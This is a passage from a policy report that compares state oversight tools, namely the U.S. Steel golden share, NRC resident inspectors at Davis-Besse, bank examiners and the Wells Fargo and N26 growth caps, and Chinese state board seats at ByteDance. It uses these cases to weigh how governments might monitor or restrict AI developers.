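In both cases the government could ask for so much because the buyer needed its approval. Nippon Steel kept adding promises while it tried to win over officials, according to Fortune (2025). It offered a board and management team made up mostly or wholly of Americans, and promised that the takeover would not lead to layoffs or plant closures. U.S. Steel itself had little reason to resist, because it had said it needed a new owner's money to keep its existing operations going.

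The government has this power only over foreign buyers. Dish Network, an American company also bidding for Sprint, pointed out in 2013 that its bid did not need CFIUS's approval. If Dish had won, CFIUS could not have demanded a security director or a veto over equipment, even though the network would have been the same.

This limits the method's use at AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so CFIUS has no foreign purchase to review when they lease chips from another American company. A large foreign investment in a developer might allow CFIUS to step in. Otherwise the government would have to find something else to offer the developer. The government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel through an $8.9 billion stock deal, Fortune (2025) reported, and proposals for state stakes in AI developers would take a similar approach.

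The state also has the most bargaining power before the deal closes, because the company has much less reason to accept new conditions once it has its approval. Officials therefore have to decide before closing what they might want to forbid ten years later.

### No yardstick and little remedy

The charter specifies precisely when U.S. Steel must ask for consent, naming plants, dates and a percentage. But it does not specify grounds for refusal, require the President to give reasons or set a deadline for his answer. The security agreement might include some of these terms, but the companies did not release it when the sale closed, according to Herald-Star (2025).

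Lutnick came closest to stating a test in public when he said that the government cared about American steelworkers and the growth of American steel. Almost any closure would fail that test, even a sensible one. EDF's commissioner, by contrast, has to show that an investment conflicts with a published plan. The European Court of Justice condemned France's powers over Elf-Aquitaine because they gave companies so little guidance, and U.S. Steel has about as little now.

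The missing deadline matters because the company needs written consent. Suppose U.S. Steel asks in 2030 to close a mill that loses $10 million a month. If nobody replies, the mill has to stay open, and by June 2035 it could have lost about $600 million even though the government never refused the request. Under Belgium's rules for its gas companies, the board's decision would have become final if the minister had not replied within a few days.

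U.S. Steel could go to court, but its position would be weak because it would be challenging a charter it had adopted and an agreement it had signed. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess a President on national security. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the former CFIUS member Harry Broadman thought the companies had little chance when they challenged Biden's prohibition, because courts had largely deferred to the government in an earlier case brought by Ralls Corporation. Even if the company won, Cooley and colleagues note, Trump or a later President could change the terms again, because Trump's order kept the clause he had used to reopen Biden's decision.

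### Speed and consent against discretion

The arrangement has advantages over a law. Trump ordered the new review in April 2025 and had a signed agreement by the middle of June, whereas the French minister took six months just to approve EDF's plan. The agreement could also set terms specific to one company, such as protecting Granite City until 2027 and the other plants until 2035. Plotinsky thought the golden share functioned much like ordinary CFIUS conditions, even if its form was unusual.

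The companies also agreed to it. In Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), Burritt called the arrangement "fantastic" and argued that the duty to spend or commit the money by the end of 2028 gave him more certainty than he had when U.S. Steel was public. That is plausible, since his owner can't easily cut the budget in a recession. But Burritt is hardly neutral, because he needs the President's goodwill to close a plant. Nippon Steel, for its part, consented while an order prohibited the purchase.

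The speed comes partly from leaving things out of the written rules. Lutnick praised Burritt's ability to settle a problem in a thirty-second conversation with the President. Competitors, unions and courts can't check such a conversation afterwards, and a company with worse connections might not get one.

Future buyers have to account for this discretion. Reuben Miller, an analyst at Mergermarket, supported the sale but warned that companies might invest less in the United States if they risked having to accept the government as a partner. Cooley and colleagues add that nothing prevents CFIUS from asking for a golden share again, even from a buyer from an allied country.

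Trump himself raised a similar worry. Before the sale closed, he told reporters that the share gave the President "total control" and that he was "a little concerned, whoever the president might be" (Newsio, 2025). Under the charter, his successors will have to act through the Treasury and Commerce departments. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, doubted that this made much difference, because those departments answer to the President.

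## Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant to watch the company every day, but only senior officials elsewhere can order a reactor to shut down. In November 2001 those officials drafted such an order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, then let the reactor run more than six weeks past their own deadline. After it shut down, the plant's operator found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid.

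The NRC has power over how a reactor is run but not over how its owner spends money, so the equivalent at an AI developer would be closer to a veto over training runs than to a veto over chip leases.

### Why the NRC moved inspectors to the plants

Before the programme, inspectors worked from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. NRC staff told the agency's commissioners that, with so little time on site, inspectors had to put considerable confidence in the companies' own records.

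In a trial that began in June 1974, two inspectors lived close enough to four sites to cover them between them. The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the idea in 1977, and the first 20 sites got resident inspectors in 1978. By the end of September 1979 the NRC had placed 40 inspectors, short of its goal of 49, partly because the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March had drawn staff away. But the accident also sped up the programme. By 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

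### The job and its limits

A resident reads the operators' logbook in the control room, watches them run the plant, and observes tests and repairs of important equipment. She also checks the company's records to see whether it fixed the problems it found. She sometimes inspects at night or at weekends. Employees can bring safety concerns directly to her. The NRC had about 150 residents in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Their assessments go into public quarterly reports, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

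Residents usually live near the plant, so they could easily become friends with the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. They can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, up from five. In a 1997 paper, the NRC thought the five-year limit had helped to keep inspectors objective, but it also described plans to test a longer one, because inspectors who have to leave take their experience of the plant with them.

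### From a finding to an order

Suppose an inspector watches a test in which an emergency pump starts too slowly. She tells the operators, who must correct the fault if it breaks the rules, and she reports it to her managers, starting with the regional office. If the problem is more than minor, the NRC rates its importance for safety. Green means very low importance. Findings rated white or higher get a more thorough review and can lead the NRC to oversee the plant more closely. If the problem is significant enough, NRC managers consider enforcement.

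To stop a reactor, a resident inspector has to persuade either the company or her own agency, and the reactor can keep running while they decide. The government's representatives at Belgium's gas companies could at least suspend a board decision for a few days by referring it to the minister.

A shutdown order needs agreement from many more people. The Davis-Besse order came from the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters. The agency's lawyers and its top staff official, the executive director for operations, agreed to it, and the commissioners received it for information.

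### The order for Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin asking the plants most vulnerable to nozzle cracks to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. The nozzles are the tubes through which the control-rod machinery passes into the reactor. If a crack ran around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor could blow it out, and the reactor would start losing its cooling water. A company that wanted more time had to explain why its plant would still meet the rules.

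FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. Samuel Collins, who ran the NRC's reactor office, set out the case for an order instead in *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*, and forwarded the order through the executive director on 21 November. The order would have required the nozzles to be free of significant defects before the plant could return to normal power, according to the NRC (2001) memo to the commissioners.

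Eight days later Collins concluded that the plant could safely run until 16 February. FirstEnergy had wanted 90 days beyond the deadline and got 47, in return for precautions such as an extra operator in the control room.

Not all the engineers had wanted this. In a show of hands, Steven Long, a member of the reactor office's staff, was one of three who voted to issue the order. He hadn't expected a simple count to matter, and the managers in the room substantially outnumbered the technical reviewers. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003), the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, stressed that the staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out the later date. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer could want the order and still accept that an accident was unlikely in the six extra weeks.

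### Who had to prove what

The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, criticised the decision in December 2002. Meserve quoted the five findings in full in his reply, two of which concern the standard of proof.

The staff had chosen 31 December as the deadline because it gave companies five months to plan an inspection, and had no scientific reason for the date. When FirstEnergy asked for longer, the staff could not explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. Meserve responded that the bulletin had always allowed a later date if a company could justify it. That is correct, but such an exception can undo a deadline. Each extra day adds only a little risk, so an official who has to defend the exact date will nearly always lose the argument.

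The Inspector General also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant, although the proper test was whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Meserve denied that the staff had raised the standard. He conceded that an order based on a breach of the plant's technical limits would have required an established breach, in this case a known leak, but said the staff had planned to use a different legal basis.

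Collins told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked the regulatory grounds, even though the lawyers had approved it. According to Meserve, no senior colleague could remember him raising such doubts. If Collins's account is right, FirstEnergy was negotiating under threat of an order that he did not believe he could issue.

### What an inspector had already seen

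On 7 March 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor vessel head, the lid through which the nozzles pass (GAO 2004). Boric acid in the leaking coolant had corroded the carbon steel. Only a thin layer of stainless steel remained at the bottom of the hole, according to Nuclear Engineering International. GAO called it the country's most serious nuclear safety issue since Three Mile Island.

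A resident inspector had seen evidence of a problem during the refuelling shutdown of 2000, almost two years before anyone found the cavity. GAO printed a picture of the rust and boric acid on the head as it looked to the inspector then. The Inspector General investigated that shutdown separately. Collins (2004), by then a deputy to the executive director, agreed in the agency's answer, *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, that the NRC had to get better at identifying such problems and responding to them. The same answer acknowledged "an institutional failure", according to Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*.

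The NRC failed in two different ways, and which one did the damage matters for the design of a veto. In 2000 it failed to see what the rust meant. In November 2001 it suspected cracked nozzles and had an order ready, but chose not to issue it. Meserve said that judging the second decision by the hole in the reactor head, which the staff did not know about, was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The nozzle cracks that FirstEnergy found were of the type and size the staff had predicted, and Meserve said none was an immediate hazard.

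The failure to recognise the corrosion in 2000 probably did more harm than the later shutdown date. Recognising it then could have brought the discovery forward by nearly two years, whereas the later date delayed it by about six and a half weeks. A personal veto would not have helped the resident inspector in 2000 unless she understood what she was looking at. She needed a corrosion specialist to see the same evidence. By November 2001 the dispute had moved to headquarters and concerned the likely growth of cracks, and being at the plant every day gave a resident little advantage in judging that.

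But the order might have led to the discovery of the corrosion by accident, because workers inspecting the nozzles in January would have had to examine the same lid. That is a reason to act on incomplete evidence when a system already shows one kind of damage, although it doesn't show how many healthy plants an official should be willing to shut down as a result.

### The weight given to cost

The Inspector General found that the later date was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company told investors in a letter, reported by Nuclear Engineering International, that replacement power cost it $10–15 million a month while the reactor was offline. A special shutdown in January would therefore have been expensive even if it had revealed no problems.

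Considering the cost did not break the agency's rules. One of the NRC's formal goals was to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden. The Inspector General accepted that the decision fitted this goal, but objected that it conflicted with the bulletin's aim of timely inspections. Meserve replied that the NRC considers burden only once it is satisfied about safety.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. If the staff believed the plant would be safe until February, saving FirstEnergy money was a legitimate reason to prefer the later date. Whether the decision was right then depends on how good that safety judgment was. Outsiders could not check it for a year, because the staff decided in November 2001 but did not document their basis until December 2002. Meserve accepted the criticism about documentation. He also accepted that the staff should have made sure they and the company understood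 the promised precautions the same way, and he told the executive director to prevent both mistakes from recurring.

### After Davis-Besse

Soon after the discovery, the NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter confirming the company's promises, including one to get the agency's approval before restarting the reactor. This gave the NRC an effective veto over the restart without an order. The agency had much more bargaining power by then because the reactor was already shut down and the hole was plain to everyone.

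An internal task force made 51 recommendations to the agency in September 2002, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), GAO said the agency still needed to respond more aggressively and comprehensively. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of that report gave an unbalanced picture of the agency's actions.

### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

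On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to reactor inspections since the present system began in 2000. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, had proposed cutting direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. A typical two-reactor site had been getting about 2,000 hours a year. The proposal was partly a response to a May 2025 executive order directing the NRC to "reduce unnecessary burdens", almost the same goal that the Inspector General had cited in the Davis-Besse case.

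Every operating plant keeps at least two residents. They lose five of their inspection procedures and keep eight, though the most important checks move into other procedures (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). Residents will also take over some work from visiting specialists, and *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' instruction to train them for it. Davis-Besse suggests that this training matters a great deal, since the inspector there had the evidence but missed its significance.

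The commissioners also kept the team inspection of how companies find and fix their own problems, but made the team smaller and set its visits three years apart. In a separate decision in January, they stopped counting white findings toward a plant's level of oversight if the company discovers them itself (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). This may encourage companies to look harder for faults, but the NRC will react less strongly to the faults they report.

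King based the cuts on 25 years of better results. Emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s, and events that could have led to an accident have fallen by about 60 per cent. These are good measures because they don't depend on how hard inspectors look. King also considered how many findings each procedure produced per hour, which is weaker evidence. Findings were lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose afterwards. A procedure can also produce few findings because inspectors don't recognise what they see.

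Critics worry more about the agency's independence. The White House budget office can now review the NRC's safety rules. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the President's orders had "essentially broken" the agency's independence (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). An unnamed NRC employee in the same article did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought inspectors would miss things. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the reactor office, said that security, radiation protection and emergency planning took a lot of time and produced few findings.

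The commissioners asked for a review of the combined effects and said the staff could restore inspections if safety declined significantly. But they also changed the test for a "more than minor" finding, a change the NRC (2026) expects to reduce the number of findings it records. A lower count in a few years will therefore be weak evidence that plants have become safer. King's paper left open whether the next generation of reactors will have resident inspectors.

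## Bank examiners and limits on a bank's growth

Unlike the NRC, bank supervisors can restrict a company's investment by stopping it from growing. From February 2018 to June 2025, the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets at $1.95 trillion. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, limited how many customers the online bank N26 could sign up each month and placed a special commissioner in the bank to monitor how it fixed its controls. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it admits with bank examiners, but the examiners who monitor a bank day to day can't limit its growth on their own.

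### The team at a large bank

Small American banks typically get one full examination a year, while the largest have a permanent team of examiners. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes how this worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose staff wrote it. The New York Fed supervised 12 of the 16 financial companies that the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system. Each company had its own team, with the equivalent of 13 full-time staff on average and 21 at most. About nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, typically worked alongside each team.

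A senior officer leads the team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Other members follow the bank's finances, main businesses or governance. They can ask for any report or data the bank produces, and they regularly receive the reports that go to its managers and directors. They often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. The team writes a plan for the year and doesn't show it to the bank.

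All this produces more paper than the team can study in detail, so examiners mostly look for changes since the last report. That detects a sudden jump in risk well, but works less well for a danger that existed before they arrived.

In the decade before 2014, the teams spent about 90 per cent of their hours in offices inside the banks. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 55 per cent, and the New York Fed was moving them permanently to its own building. Examiners could by then read a bank's internal systems remotely, and managers wanted them to share information with colleagues and keep some distance from the bank. A monitor at an AI developer might not need a desk there either, if she could read its systems remotely.

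### Confidential findings and formal actions

When examiners find a weakness, the mildest step is to issue a written "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix within a reasonable period. A "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. Supervisors can also negotiate a confidential agreement, which often restricts the bank while it fixes the problem, or take formal action such as a cease-and-desist order. They don't have to try the milder steps first.

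The table shows what supervisors did at the New York Fed's 12 companies between January 2011 and November 2014. The figures come from Eisenbach and colleagues, who rounded the counts to the nearest ten.

| Action | Public? | Number issued | Average age of those still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | No | 1,340 | 1.7 years |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | No | 160 | 1.8 years |
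| Confidential agreement | No | 20 | 2.3 years |
| Formal action | Mostly | 20 | 2.7 years |

The "immediate" matters still open had been open for almost two years on average. This average overstates the usual delay because the hardest problems stay open longest, but the matters that supervisors had closed also took a year on average. A frontier AI developer can release several models in that time.

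Only formal actions have legal force. If a bank breaks the terms of one, the Federal Reserve can fine it, restrict its growth or make it sell assets. New York Fed staff draft these actions with staff at the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington, and senior officials sign them.

Supervisors also rate each bank from 1 to 5, and a poor rating can keep a bank from getting permission to merge or open branches. The Federal Reserve reviews the capital plans of the largest banks every year, and if it objects to a plan, it restricts the bank's dividends and share buybacks.

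### The cap on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets on 2 February 2018 in response to what it called "widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns". Particle.news puts the cap at $1.95 trillion in *Federal Reserve Removes $1.95 Trillion Asset Cap on Wells Fargo*. Wells Fargo also committed to replacing four directors that year, according to a press release that House Financial Services Committee Democrats cite in a letter to the Federal Reserve.

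A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made and the securities it has bought, so the cap limited Wells Fargo's total investment but let its managers choose the investments. If the bank had reached the limit and wanted to lend another $5 billion to car buyers, it would have had to reduce its other assets by $5 billion, perhaps by selling bonds. The Federal Reserve did not have to decide whether the car loans were a good idea, whereas EDF's commissioner has to compare each investment with a plan.

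A cap on an AI developer's total compute would save the government the same work. But the developer would choose what to cut, and it might cut safety research before turning away customers.

Before the cap could be lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the improvements, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). Wells Fargo (2025) said the requirements covered board effectiveness and the company-wide compliance and operational risk programmes. The Federal Reserve then made its own assessment, and its board voted unanimously on 3 June 2025 to lift the cap.

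The rest of the 2018 order stayed in force until 5 March 2026. To end it, the bank had to show that its improvements worked and complete a second outside review, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

No public figure shows what the cap cost, because nobody knows how fast Wells Fargo would have grown without it. But the bank clearly wanted the cap removed. When the Fed lifted it, Wells Fargo gave each of its 215,000 full-time employees $2,000, about $430 million in all. Analysts expected the bank to seek more commercial deposits and expand its trading. Its shares rose sharply, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025), which called the cap an "unprecedented punishment".

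It is harder to tell whether the cap itself improved the bank. RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had led the Fed's bank supervision until February 2025, credited the improvement to the bank's management, its board and strict supervision. The cap gave managers a strong reason to finish the repairs, but they still needed more than seven years. The Democrats' letter also lists other penalties on the bank, including a $385 million settlement over insurance in 2019 and a $35 million fine from the securities regulator. Fines often punish conduct from years earlier, so they are weak evidence about the state of the bank's controls in 2025.

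### N26's new customers

The German regulator BaFin limited N26's growth because it blamed the bank's rapid expansion for weaknesses in risk management. BaFin first appointed a special commissioner there in May 2021, over failures in the bank's checks against money laundering. On 5 October it ordered N26 to accept no more than 50,000 new customers a month and to hold no more than €500 million in loans secured on property, according to BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021). The order became final on 6 November. BaFin expected slower growth to free staff for identity checks and for reporting suspicious payments.

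N26 had been adding 170,000 customers a month, according to Banking Dive, citing the Financial Times, so the limit cut its intake by about 70 per cent. Banking Dive also mentions an initial limit of 70,000, which is not in BaFin's announcement. BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 in December 2023, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Germany's financial regulator Bafin lifts growth limitations for N26*, and removed it on 1 June 2024.

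The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, set out the commissioner's powers in *Bestellung eines Sonderbeauftragten durch die Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht* (2023). A special commissioner may attend every meeting of the bank's governing bodies as an adviser, enter its offices, read its books and question its staff. The bank pays the commissioner, but BaFin sets the amount. In serious cases, for instance if a director is unfit for the job, BaFin can give the commissioner that director's powers.

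At N26 the commissioner watched and reported. BaFin set the limit on customers under a different section of the banking law and consulted the commissioner about easing it. This division of labour is worth copying because the person inside the company knows whether it has actually fixed its problems, while the decision about how fast it may grow stays with the regulator, who has less contact with the managers.

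The law is less precise about when BaFin may send a commissioner. BaFin can't send one routinely or as a spot check, but the statute gives only an open-ended list of occasions when it can. German legal scholars have asked whether that list is definite enough to satisfy the constitution, and no court had decided the question by October 2023. The European Court of Justice ruled against France's powers over Elf-Aquitaine because they were similarly vague, although it was applying different law.

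The limit did not bring quick results, although N26 says it spent more than €100 million on compliance and related systems and staff in about two years. In May 2024 BaFin fined N26 €9.2 million for late reports of suspicious payments in 2022, the first full year under the limit. A special audit in 2024 found serious deficiencies in risk management, complaint handling and the organisation of lending. In December 2025 BaFin banned new mortgage lending in the Netherlands, demanded extra capital and appointed another monitor, according to Banking Dive and Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025). N26 may well have fixed its money-laundering checks by the time it could grow freely again, but a regulator that ties a limit to one weakness may have to lift the limit while other weaknesses remain.

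### Whether closer supervision helps

Supervisors spend more time at banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) avoided this problem by matching banks that were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks that ranked lower in theirs. Supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in each district, and a bank that ranks fourth in a district with few large banks might rank fifteenth in New York.

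The five largest banks in a district received 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than banks of the same size outside the top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog. The top-five banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and were less affected by industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

This is fairly good evidence, since a bank's rank depends partly on which other banks happen to be in its district. The leading bank in a small district may still differ from the bank it is matched with in other ways, such as its hold on local customers. The largest banks are also hard to match, because few others are close to their size. The study compares more supervision with less, so its finding about growth doesn't apply to a cap like Wells Fargo's, which limits growth on purpose.

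### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It depended heavily on uninsured deposits and on a single industry, technology, which left it exposed when interest rates rose and that industry slowed. According to the Federal Reserve, its examiners had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported that that was about three times as many as at similar banks.

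Barr oversaw the official review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, which was carried out by staff who had not supervised the bank. He listed failures by the bank's directors and managers first among the causes (Federal Reserve, 2023). He also concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they did find weaknesses, they did too little to make the bank fix them quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had failed in the same two ways at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where an inspector did not recognize what the rust meant and managers later held back an order.

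Barr traced part of the problem to a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and to less assertive supervision. Staff had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, according to passages quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The blog called these conclusions both the most interesting and the most nebulous in the review.

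A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) rejected that diagnosis, saying the examiners had been "plenty assertive", but about compliance processes rather than the risks that sank the bank. The count of 31 findings fits either account. If most of them concerned paperwork, pressing harder would only have improved the bank's paperwork. Barr's explanation also suited him, since it put part of the blame on earlier leaders of the Federal Reserve. But Barr also criticised the supervisors' judgment, so the two accounts overlap more than the witness acknowledged.

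In *Bank Supervision* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, warned about slow escalation of supervisors' concerns. It said that before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, supervisors had found underlying risks at big banks but had not always acted on them. GAO asked the Federal Reserve to update its guidelines for escalating concerns, and the Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

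One remedy would be an automatic rule that a bank may not grow while it has overdue findings. With such a rule, the decision at Silicon Valley Bank would not have depended on hesitant supervisors. But an examiner who knew that a finding would freeze a bank's growth might not write it.

### Regulatory capture

Some examiners hesitate because they have come to see things the bank's way. GAO defines regulatory capture as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense because of something those interests have done, according to CU Times' *OCC Lacks Policies to Avoid Regulatory Capture, GAO Says* (2019). That definition covers an examiner influenced by a job offer or a favour. It applies less clearly to one who has spent years listening to the same managers, although the effect on her findings could be the same.

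The best-known accusation came from Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner who had secretly recorded meetings. She sued after losing her job, saying the Fed had fired her over findings critical of Goldman Sachs. A court dismissed the suit, but this did not settle whether her managers had been too lenient with the bank. In a later case, a former Goldman employee admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the New York Fed, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

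GAO looked for weaknesses of this kind at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,300 banks and other financial institutions. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) made nine recommendations. The OCC did not collect enough information to apply its own policy on conflicts of interest, for example when it put together an examination team. The OCC seems to have accepted one recommendation and rejected five, according to RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019).

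One disagreement was over whether to keep early drafts of examiners' conclusions. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reported that the OCC saw little purpose in keeping them and said that extra files made the important ones harder to find. The filing concern is reasonable, but an early draft may be the only proof that a manager softened a finding before the bank saw it. Segarra's complaint was about roughly this kind of pressure.

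### The revolving door and other remedies

Examiners often know more about a bank than anyone else outside it, which makes them attractive to hire. An examiner who hopes for a job at the bank may go easy on it. Or she may be tougher on it, because a reputation for finding problems makes her more valuable. A regulator can check whether job prospects influenced examiners by reviewing the past work of those who leave for the industry, but only if it knows where they went. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, did not collect that information, according to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020).

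Cooling-off periods make examiners wait after leaving the regulator before they can join a bank they supervised. The OCC places extra restrictions on later jobs for staff in certain large-bank supervision posts. Such rules reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, but they also make the work less attractive to skilled people, and a regulator with weak examiners can miss as many problems as a captured one.

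Rotation limits how familiar examiners become with the bank they supervise. The Federal Reserve generally moves the heads of its large-bank teams after at most five years. From 2000 to 2014 they stayed about 2.3 years on average, barely long enough to see one difficult problem through from discovery to repair. The NRC, by contrast, lengthened its limit to seven years. The FDIC did not require its case managers to rotate, although it rotated the examiners in charge at large banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, which cites a 2024 GAO report.

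Examinations that cover several banks at once make it harder for a team that is friendly with its bank to protect it. In 2014, such examinations made up about half the work of the New York teams. A committee from across the Federal Reserve also approved the ratings of all the largest companies, usually at the same sitting, so a team that proposed a generous rating had to defend it alongside the other companies' ratings. These comparisons help little if the whole agency has become more lenient, as Barr believed it had before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

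GAO's reports mostly examine whether agencies have such policies and follow them, not how much the policies change examiners' decisions. Hirtle and colleagues found that extra hours of examiners' attention made banks' loans safer, which is some indirect evidence that examiners weren't simply serving the banks. But the study can't show whether rotation, cooling-off periods or joint examinations contributed to this result.

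## State board seats and officials in Chinese technology companies

Critics worry that Chinese technology companies can't refuse the officials inside them, whereas bank regulators worry that examiners will grow too close to the banks they supervise. In 2021 a state-appointed director gained a formal say over investment plans at ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. ByteDance also develops AI models, so his seat is probably the closest thing yet to a government monitor with power over an AI developer's investments. But no public record shows him, or any other state director at a Chinese technology company, blocking an investment. The Chinese government stopped an AI deal in April 2026 through an order from a regulator outside the company.

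The Chinese state involves itself in private technology companies in three main ways. State funds buy "special management shares", stakes of about 1 per cent that carry special rights. The Communist Party organises its members inside companies into branches and committees. Local governments post officials to companies as go-betweens.

### Where the 1 per cent shares came from

President Xi Jinping encouraged special management shares in 2013 as part of media reform, according to the corporate data company Sayari (2026). A government fund would take a small stake in a large media company or its subsidiary, so that the company could grow with private and foreign money while the government kept some influence. Sayari thinks Xi probably wanted cooperation between the Party and these industries more than limits on private companies.

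Such a share could reduce the state's control over a company it already owned, but it increased the state's control over internet companies that had always been private. State-backed buyers of these stakes get a board seat, a veto over important business decisions, or both, according to investingLive (2023), which relays a Financial Times report.

The known stakes are mostly in media businesses. In April 2020 a state-backed company invested in a unit of the social network Weibo and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, NDTV reported. In January 2023 an arm of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took 1 per cent of an Alibaba digital media subsidiary. A director with the same name as one of the regulator's officials joined the same day, according to Daily Maverick's *Alibaba, Tencent fall on report Beijing taking golden shares* (2023). The journalists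 Oster and Osawa described the ByteDance stake as part of an effort to oversee online media and news, as the state had long done with newspapers and television. The shares therefore seem to exist mainly to control what people read and watch, with any power over investment a by-product.

### The share in ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary

WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology belongs to three state bodies: the national broadcaster, the investment arm of Beijing's city government and a fund under the internet regulator, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021). On 30 April 2021 the company took 1 per cent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, which holds some of the licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao (Business Standard (2021) gives the same date).

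The Chinese state paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, for its stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. The subsidiary had just raised its registered capital, the sum its owners formally commit, from 10 million yuan to 200 million. The state paid exactly 1 per cent of the new figure, so the price probably had little to do with what the business was worth.

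The state got one of three board seats at a ByteDance subsidiary and filled it with an official named Wu Shugang. The subsidiary's charter gave him a say over "business strategy and investment plans", mergers and the division of profits, according to The Irish Times (2023). He could also vote on the group's top three executives and their pay. The other two directors could outvote him on some issues, but he could control content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. He could appoint the chief censor, whom Chinese internet companies call the "editor in chief", according to the NZ Herald.

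Suppose the subsidiary's board considers a 10-billion-yuan data centre, and Wu objects because he would rather the company spent the money on moderating videos. The other two directors can outvote him if the charter lets a simple majority approve investment plans, but he has a veto if it requires all three to agree. Even a veto would cover only this subsidiary, and ByteDance may pay for much of its AI work through others.

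A person familiar with the deal told BusinessLIVE that ByteDance negotiated to have the state invest in its Beijing subsidiary rather than in the holding company, which also owns the overseas businesses. A TikTok representative told Canadian members of parliament that she understood Chinese law to require the stake for purposes such as content and media licensing. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the Chinese subsidiary had no oversight of TikTok and did not sit above it in the group.

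That account correctly describes where the share sits but understates what it covers, since a licensing arrangement doesn't need a say over mergers, profits and executive pay. Critics, on the other hand, overstate the share's powers. The Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok* argues that the board seat gives an official direct influence over the management of TikTok's algorithm, the software that chooses which videos users see. None of Wu's known rights gave him that. He might still have had informal influence over the algorithm, since managers who needed his cooperation in Beijing had a reason to listen to him about other things.

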